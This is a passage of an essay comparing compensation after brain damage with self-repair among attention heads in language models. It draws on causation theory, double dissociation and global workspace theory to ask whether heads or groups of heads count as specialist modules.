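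Hartwigsen, Stockert and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term modulation of the lesioned language network*, used stimulation to temporarily disrupt parts of the left frontal lobe in 12 patients who had recovered relatively well from strokes further back in the left hemisphere. Syllable judgements took 2,411 milliseconds on average after stimulation of the posterior part of the inferior frontal gyrus, compared with 1,888 after stimulation of the anterior part and 1,895 after fake stimulation. The posterior part mattered for the task, but it also matters in healthy people, and the experiment had no healthy comparison group. The slowing therefore doesn't show that the area had taken over anything from the damaged tissue.

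### Compensation or release from inhibition?

After a left-hemisphere stroke, the right hemisphere often becomes more active during language tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. *Alteration of network connectivity in stroke patients with apraxia of speech* describes the two main positions. The first is that areas on the right have weaker versions of their left-hemisphere counterparts' abilities and become active to support language. The second, called the transcallosal disinhibition hypothesis, is that the right hemisphere becomes more active because the left no longer inhibits it, and that this can interfere with recovery.

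The second position starts from the idea that the hemispheres constantly inhibit each other through the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between them. As *Transcranial Direct-Current Stimulation and Behavioral Training* explains, more activity in one hemisphere means stronger inhibition of the matching areas in the other. Damage on the left would therefore weaken its inhibition of the right, and the right would then inhibit what remains of the left more strongly.

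Each position has experimental support. Hartwigsen and colleagues cite several studies in which patients with aphasia spoke better after stimulation that reduced activity in the right hemisphere, which suggests that the activity had been interfering with their speech. However, the fact that some patients deteriorated after a second injury, on the right, suggests that activity there had been helping them. *Naturalistic language assessment and brain-network biomarkers in post-stroke aphasia for precision neurorehabilitation* concludes that right-hemisphere activity can be helpful, inefficient or harmful, depending on factors such as the size of the lesion, how much of the left hemisphere still works, and the time since the stroke.

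Correlations between activity and performance have not settled the matter. Among the 12 patients with both a stroke and a virtual lesion, those whose syllable judgements slowed the most also showed the largest increase in activity in the right supramarginal gyrus. Hartwigsen and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to compensate. In *Adaptive Plasticity in the Healthy Language Network*, suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe in healthy people increased activity in its counterpart on the right. The people who responded fastest had the most activity on the right, and this too was interpreted as compensation. If both slower and faster responses can be signs of compensation, the correlation alone is a weak test of it.

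The stroke patients with a more intact fibre tract between the right parietal and frontal lobes slowed less after stimulation, as expected if the right hemisphere was helping. The tract's condition explained 42% of the variation between patients, but there were only 12 patients, and people with healthier tracts may differ in other ways. The group as a whole showed no significant increase in activity anywhere.

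Activity can also change for reasons unrelated to performance. In monkeys with a brain injury, *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* found that premotor activity on the injured side changed more when the animals used the unaffected arm, although that arm's muscle activity was normal. The researchers conclude that at least some of the reorganisation had causes other than performance.

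This dispute closely resembles the one over counterweights, where Ahmad and colleagues also treat release from inhibition as an alternative to compensation. But both can be true of the same part, because release explains why the part becomes more active, while compensation describes what that activity achieves. Both are true of the backup heads, which copy the right name more once the name movers no longer inhibit them.

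Testing whether a response helps means preventing it and seeing whether performance gets worse. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and performance did get worse. Suppressing the right hemisphere seems to help some stroke patients and harm others, so there may be no single answer. The right hemisphere may also take part in language before any damage. Hartwigsen, Price and colleagues (2010) found in *The right posterior inferior frontal gyrus contributes to phonological word decisions* that it helps healthy people judge the sounds of words. An area that already has a role could become more active through release and still be useful, as the backup heads are.

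### Which differences weaken the analogy?

| | Language model after an ablation | Brain after damage or silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | None, because the weights are fixed | None needed within seconds, but essential to much slow recovery |
| Flow of information | One forward pass | Areas exchange signals repeatedly |
| Parts that can respond | Only components that run later | Any surviving area with a suitable connection |
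| Earlier exposure to damage | Dropout in some models, otherwise none | Injury and noise, during evolution and life |
| Removing the substitute as well | Larger loss | Recovered function declines again |

Recovery from a stroke is not a good comparison for self-repair because it can involve learning. When neurons change what they respond to over several days, they may not have been able to do the lost neurons' job when the damage occurred, so their success is not evidence that the two groups' functions already overlapped. This kind of recovery is more like the pruning experiment by Voita and colleagues, in which the remaining heads kept training and some acquired new functions. The objection doesn't apply to the mouse premotor cortex, which restored its signal in the middle of a trial. Virtual lesions in people fall somewhere between stroke recovery and the mouse result.

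When compensation is immediate, the main remaining difference between brains and transformers is how information flows. In the mice, the intact hemisphere sent the plan back to the one that had lost it, and both had recovered by the end of the wait. A transformer can't restore an ablated head's output within a pass, so later components can only make up for the effects of its loss. A later head also can't suppress an earlier one, so transformers have no direct counterpart to the harmful loop that some researchers suspect after a stroke, in which the intact side suppresses the damaged side. Later components can still worsen the result, but only by passing on errors or adding their own.

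This difference weakens any claim that brains and transformers compensate by the same mechanism, but it weakens the comparison between their parts less. In either system, a function can survive because another part already supports it. For example, while one premotor hemisphere was silent, the other kept the plan on its own, without needing a loop.

In a transformer, only later components can respond to the loss of a head, so a head in the same layer or an earlier one can't compensate even if it has exactly the right ability. A failure to compensate therefore doesn't show that no other head shares the lost head's ability. In a brain, a healthy area's failure to respond is somewhat better evidence that it can't help, although its connection to the damaged area may be missing or too weak.

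Exposure to damage matters mainly for explaining why compensation exists. Brains evolved and develop in animals that get injured, so they may have backups partly because backups are useful. We can't assume this about a model trained without dropout. But degeneracy concerns what parts can do, not how they came to do it, so this difference is no reason to reject calling backup heads degenerate.

Robustness to damage may not require exposure to it. Chen and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks with two halves on a version of the mouse task, without silencing either half during training. The networks could withstand silencing if their units were nonlinear, the connections between the halves started out weak, and training changed only the connections within each half. Some networks without these features learned the task but were not robust. The robust networks also developed the rule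 seen in the mice, in which a half with a clear signal is little affected by the other. In the mice, a stronger version of this rule was associated with better performance on undisturbed trials, perhaps because it also protects the plan from ordinary noise. A system could therefore become tolerant of damage as a side effect of doing its normal job well, as Rushing and Nanda suspect happens in language models.

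## What makes something a specialist, and what global workspace theory requires

Long before anyone ablated an attention head, neurologists worked out what a brain area does from the abilities that patients lost after damage to it. This method can fail if the rest of the brain compensates for the loss. Researchers who study language models use the same method and face the same problem. To find out whether a head is a specialist, they need a way to identify its normal function that still works when other heads compensate. They also need to know how much global workspace theory requires of a specialist.

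### Double dissociation

In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described a patient with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus who could hardly speak but still understood most of what he heard. De Wit and Matheson describe other patients who speak fluently but incoherently and have trouble understanding speech. Their damage is typically further back, in the left superior temporal gyrus.

Neither kind of patient would prove much alone. If Broca's patient were the only case, the explanation might be that speaking is harder than understanding, so any damage would affect speech first. Patients who speak fluently but understand poorly make this explanation unlikely. In the combined pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one task and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. They take it as evidence that the two tasks depend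 on partly separate processes. Real cases are seldom this clean. The fluent patients' speech, for example, is also abnormal.

Researchers at Anthropic have found a similar pattern in Claude, the company's language model. Their 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies a direction in the residual stream for each word in the vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word later. In one experiment, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one.

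*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes how removing the direction for the implied concept in layers 9–13 hardly affected naming but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Removing it in layers 18–22 made the model less likely to produce the concept under either instruction, which impaired naming but not avoidance. This is a double dissociation, although it separates two stages in the handling of one concept rather than two components of the network.

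### The assumption that damage doesn't reorganise the rest

To infer normal function from damage, researchers must also assume that a damaged mind is the normal one with a local change, not a newly organised one. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza made this assumption explicit in the 1980s. If it holds, whatever a patient can no longer do reveals what the missing part did. Caramazza allowed that patients might compensate with processes they already had, but then their performance no longer shows directly how much the missing part contributed.

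The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated brain-injured soldiers from the First World War, had already rejected this interpretation of damage. Frisch describes a veteran at Goldstein's institute who had lost the primary visual cortex on one side, and therefore half of his visual field. Fairly quickly and without training, the sharpest point of his vision moved towards the middle of what he could still see, and its position varied with the scene. One would expect it to be at the edge of the remaining field, where the centre of his gaze now fell. Goldstein concluded that the organism reacts to damage as well as losing something to it.

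An ablated language model satisfies one part of Caramazza's assumption better than any patient could, because its weights are fixed and it cannot develop a new process in response to the damage. But the remaining components behave differently after the ablation, so subtracting the damaged model's performance from the normal model's would attribute only 5% of the logit difference to the three name movers.

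Self-repair can also hide a double dissociation. Suppose head A copies names and head B, in a later layer, copies dates, and each contributes two logits on its own task. If neither can compensate for the other, removing A lowers performance on names by two logits and doesn't affect dates, and removing B does the reverse. Now suppose B can also copy names when A fails to. Removing A then has no effect on either task. Removing B still lowers performance on dates by two logits, because A runs too early to respond. A researcher would find a specialist for dates and none for names, although both heads normally do the same jobs as before. The absence of a dissociation is therefore weak evidence against specialists in a transformer.

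### Preemption and actual causation

Philosophers have a similar problem with events that have a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had missed. Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have occurred without some action. Under this "but-for" test, Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered anyway. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines as a case where either of two routes could have produced the outcome, but only one operates and the other is prevented from operating.

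A primary head and a perfectly dormant backup have the same structure. Let a be 1 if the primary head A copies the right name and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be 1 if the backup head B is intact. B copies the name only if it is intact and A has failed, and the model gives the right answer if either head copies the name:

b = r × (1 − a)

answer = max(a, b)

In the intact model, a is 1, b is 0 and the answer is right. If we remove A, a falls to 0, b rises to 1 and the answer is still right. A therefore fails the but-for test for causing the answer, although it was the only head that copied the name in the intact model.

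Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, solves this by letting us hold other variables at their actual values. B's actual output was 0. If we hold it there and remove A, the answer is wrong, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because A's actual output was 1 and the answer stays right without B whatever else we hold fixed. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to take values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and needed extra conditions to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause.

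Both heads might instead copy the name at the same time, when either alone would be enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Halpern's example is a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have started alone. Holding B at its actual value no longer makes the answer depend on the other head, because that value is now 1 and keeps the answer right. The answer changes only if both heads are changed, so the pair is the cause and each head is part of it.

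| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove A and hold B at its actual output | Status of A | Status of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B acts only if A fails (preemption) | Answer survives | Answer lost | Cause | Not a cause |
| Both act and either is enough (overdetermination) | Answer survives | Answer survives | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Both act and both are needed | Answer lost | Answer lost | Cause | Cause |

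Interpretability researchers already do something close to Halpern's test when they freeze the backup heads at their normal outputs while removing the name movers, or when they measure a direct effect, which holds everything else fixed. McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate once that layer is removed, and suggested using Halpern's framework to answer this. Under that framework, the original layer is clearly responsible if the backup is fully dormant.

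Overdetermination is more contested. Halpern's earlier definitions count the lightning and the match as full causes, and so does the new one if the model includes variables for how the fire started. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that the new one is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition break a constraint that follows from the ordinary meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination".

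Another of Halpern's examples raises a more serious difficulty for language models. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the assassin's action fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the test counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

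Suppose a head adds 1 logit in favour of the right name, a neuron responds to the head by subtracting 1, and other components favour the right name by 0.3. If we hold the neuron at −1 and remove the head, the total falls to −0.7 and the model gives the wrong name. This test counts the head as a cause of the right answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Halpern thinks that judgements about which situations are normal can resolve such cases. In a network, "normal" might mean a combination of internal values that ordinary text could produce, but freezing one component while removing another seldom creates such a combination. Researchers therefore also need to examine what the frozen component was doing, because the test gives the same result whether that component was backing up the head or counteracting it.

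### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) brought these distinctions into interpretability and classed backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the primary head but not the backup. This is true when the backup compensates only partly, because removing the primary head still reduces performance somewhat. If the backup compensates completely, ablating heads one at a time misses both.

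The backup heads in GPT-2 small already contribute to the answer in the intact model, so they are not a pure case of preemption either. Part of their effect adds to that of the name movers, and only the rest is held back. Mueller considers the objection that effects in a network are matters of degree, so it is wrong to ask whether a component is a cause or not. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, which brings back the same problems.

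Overdetermination would be harder to detect than preemption, because there is no known primary to remove first. Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third. Either alone can bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one makes little difference and a researcher might dismiss both. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, so researchers can measure the effect of each.

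In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, a second detects political terms, and both help to predict country names. On a narrow set of questions, they may have almost the same effect and look redundant, although they respond to different things. Mueller recommends testing components on varied text, and activating them where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active.

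Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, developed a method that does part of this by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. Ordinary ablation corrupts one input at a time during a normal run, so it misses OR gates, where the other inputs keep the receiver working. Starting with a corrupted run and restoring one input at a time finds OR gates but misses AND gates, because restoring one input is not enough. Both procedures find ADDER gates, so comparing their results shows which kind of gate a connection belongs to.

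They applied the method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and checked it by removing one or two inputs to the same component. Removing one input to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one input to an OR gate had little effect. The inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same role in the circuit, while AND gates typically joined components with different roles. One would expect this if the circuit had specialised roles and several heads could fill each of them.

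However, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, so interchangeable inputs seem to account for only a small part of it. The proportions also depended on the search method, with one method finding similar numbers of all three kinds and another finding mostly ADDER gates.

OR gates also describe overdetermination better than they describe a dormant backup. A dormant backup outputs nothing in a normal run, so corrupting or restoring its output would have no effect. Both procedures would miss the backup unless a researcher removed the primary head first.

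### From causes to specialists

Even a perfect test of causation would not settle whether a head is a specialist. Halpern's definition of causation covers claims about one event, such as that David's smoking caused David's cancer, but not general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. We can use it to show that head 9.9 helped to produce "Mary" in one sentence, but calling 9.9 a name mover is a claim about many sentences. Calling it a specialist also implies that there are many other things it doesn't do. A head that helped to cause every answer on every task would pass Halpern's test each time without being a specialist.

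de Wit and Matheson doubt that such general descriptions are possible for brains. They argue that no part of the brain has a specific computational function independent of context, so an explanation of a mechanism must always state the task. In one experiment they cite, people watched videos in a scanner while looking for either humans or vehicles, and the responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted towards whatever they were looking for. In another, sighted people wore blindfolds during five days of intensive braille training. By the end, their occipital cortex, which normally processes vision, had become causally involved in touch. de Wit and Matheson think that even the boundaries between parts can change with the task.

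Self-repair fits this account easily. Removing the name movers changes the context, and the backup heads behave differently in the new one. "Head 10.2 copies both names equally while the name movers are working" would be an acceptable description, but "head 10.2 is a backup" would be incomplete.

But a description tied to one setting predicts little about other settings. Heads also seem more stable than this account suggests, since the IOI heads kept their roles when researchers altered the sentences. A component can change its response without changing its function. For example, a name mover attends to a different word in every sentence but always copies the name it attends to. The braille result is stronger evidence of a change in function, but that change took days of learning, which is impossible for a model with fixed weights.

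### What global workspace theory asks of a specialist

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, trace it to Baars's idea that the brain contains "specialized, largely independent modular processors". Their examples are vision, language and motor control, which they say rest on fast, parallel and encapsulated circuits. A process is encapsulated if it works on its own kind of input without using information from the rest of the mind. For example, two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

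Researchers who assess AI systems use a simpler condition. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into a list of indicators, which *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces. The first indicator for global workspace theory is "Multiple specialised systems capable of operating in parallel (modules)". *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the same wording. The theory's other three indicators are a limited-capacity workspace with selective attention, broadcast of its contents to all modules, and the ability to use the workspace to query modules in succession.

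The first indicator therefore requires specialisation and the ability to run in parallel. It mentions neither encapsulation nor overlap, and it doesn't require that losing a module means losing its function. Dehaene and Naccache don't require that last condition either, and nor does *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), which lists perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control as the main modules. According to *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a later paper by Butlin and colleagues, the indicators can inform how confident we should be that a system is conscious, so they are not strict pass-or-fail tests.

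*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) comes closest to banning overlap. It discusses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many processing blocks. It accepts that these experts are differentiated, but objects that they share one representational space and have no workspace, whereas the theory's modules hold "separate representational commitments". This condition concerns how modules represent information, so two modules could meet it and still be able to do the same job. Attention heads might not meet it, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

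A theory of the brain seems unlikely to require that specialists be irreplaceable. Under that requirement, self-repair would be strong evidence that many attention heads are not specialists, but some of the brain's own specialists would also be in doubt. For example, the premotor area in one hemisphere of a mouse can briefly lose its activity while the other hemisphere keeps the movement plan.

Self-repair is more relevant to independence. The name movers' output normally turns the backup heads' attention away from the right name, so what a backup does depends on another head's output. Strictly encapsulated processors wouldn't interfere with one another in this way. However, Dehaene and Naccache describe processors as only "largely" independent, and in their theory processors also respond to what others have placed in the workspace. One could describe the name movers' output as a message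 of this kind, which the backups receive. To decide between these descriptions, researchers would have to find out whether the signal that restrains the backups is available to many components or only to a few.

### Whether anyone treats heads as workspace modules

Nobody seems to have argued in print that single attention heads are the specialists of a global workspace. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) comes closest. It says that heads compress information into parts of the residual stream that all later layers can read, though only within one forward pass. Heads would then supply information to something like a workspace. But the paper uses the example to show how hard it is to be sure whether an architecture satisfies an indicator.

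The Anthropic researchers say they do not claim that language models contain the "specialized, encapsulated processors" of global workspace theory. They find "no obviously separable input processors", and the broadcast they describe happens within a single pass instead of through recurrent loops. Their claim to have found a global workspace is about a small set of representations that the model can report and reason with, and it does not depend on finding modules.

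Dehaene and Naccache interpret the same results more favorably. They agree that a transformer's initial architecture doesn't separate encapsulated modules from a workspace, but say that this distinction appears with training. Their evidence is a difference between flexible and routine processing. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with "French", Claude identified a Spanish passage as French but could still continue it in Spanish. This suggests that continuing the text relies on processes outside the workspace, but it doesn't show how many there are or whether any corresponds to a head.

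### A head, a group of heads or a larger subsystem

Single heads have some of the properties of a specialist, since many have a recognisable function and all the heads in a layer run in parallel. The main problem is that their tasks are too small. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the modules as working on vision, hearing, memory, language and motor control. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives narrower examples, such as detecting motion and recognising objects, but even these are much larger tasks than copying a name from one position to another.

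Broadcast is also a bigger problem than self-repair for treating single heads as specialists. A head in layer 9 cannot read what layer 10 writes, at any position, until the model has chosen a token and taken it back in as input. Contents that enter the residual stream late therefore cannot reach all the heads. Self-repair shows only that other components can do a head's job, and the theory doesn't require a head to be the only one that can.

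A group of heads with one role is a better candidate for a specialist. If the specialist for copying names consists of the name movers and their backups, self-repair happens inside the specialist, and it is not surprising that the function survives the loss of three members. Chen and colleagues found OR gates that join components with the same role, which supports this grouping. A specialist also does not need dedicated hardware. Dehaene and Naccache point out that Claude's workspace shares its neurons with other processing, and they regard such details as largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. The same reasoning would allow a specialist to share heads with other specialists.

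It is hard to decide where the group ends. Even after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and all eight backups, about half of the logit difference remained, so other components must also support the answer. Adding the heads that their method selected to the known circuit reduced their measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads to the group until its removal eliminated the function would produce a "specialist" for almost any function, since removing enough of a network destroys everything it does.

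Researchers should therefore also select the group by something other than the damage its removal causes, and removing it should leave other functions intact. The Anthropic researchers have come close to this with what they call broadcast heads. They used the weights alone to measure how strongly each head passes on the directions associated with words and how faithfully it copies them. They selected the top 1% of heads in the layers where the workspace operates.

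They then inserted concepts into the model's activations and asked whether it noticed. Switching off the broadcast heads together reduced how often it reported the inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off equally large random groups from the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random groups, so the loss was selective. The remaining heads evidently didn't make up for it. But the broadcast heads specialise in relaying the workspace's contents between positions, so they are better evidence that a group of heads can be a specialist than that a model has specialists that supply a workspace.

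Larger subsystems fit the theory best. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) considers systems with separate input and output modules for images, sounds or text, joined by a lower-dimensional space that "looks a lot like a global workspace". Self-repair among attention heads would happen within one of these modules, much as neurons in the visual cortex might compensate for one another. It would not affect whether the module is a specialist, just as losing a few neurons does not affect whether the visual system is one.

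To test subsystems, researchers would need to disable a whole module, such as the one that processes images, and see whether another could do its job. The hydra experiments removed whole attention layers, but a layer is a unit of the architecture and contains heads with many different functions. In a model that handles only text, anyone running this test would first have to find the subsystems, and the Anthropic researchers saw no obvious boundaries between them.
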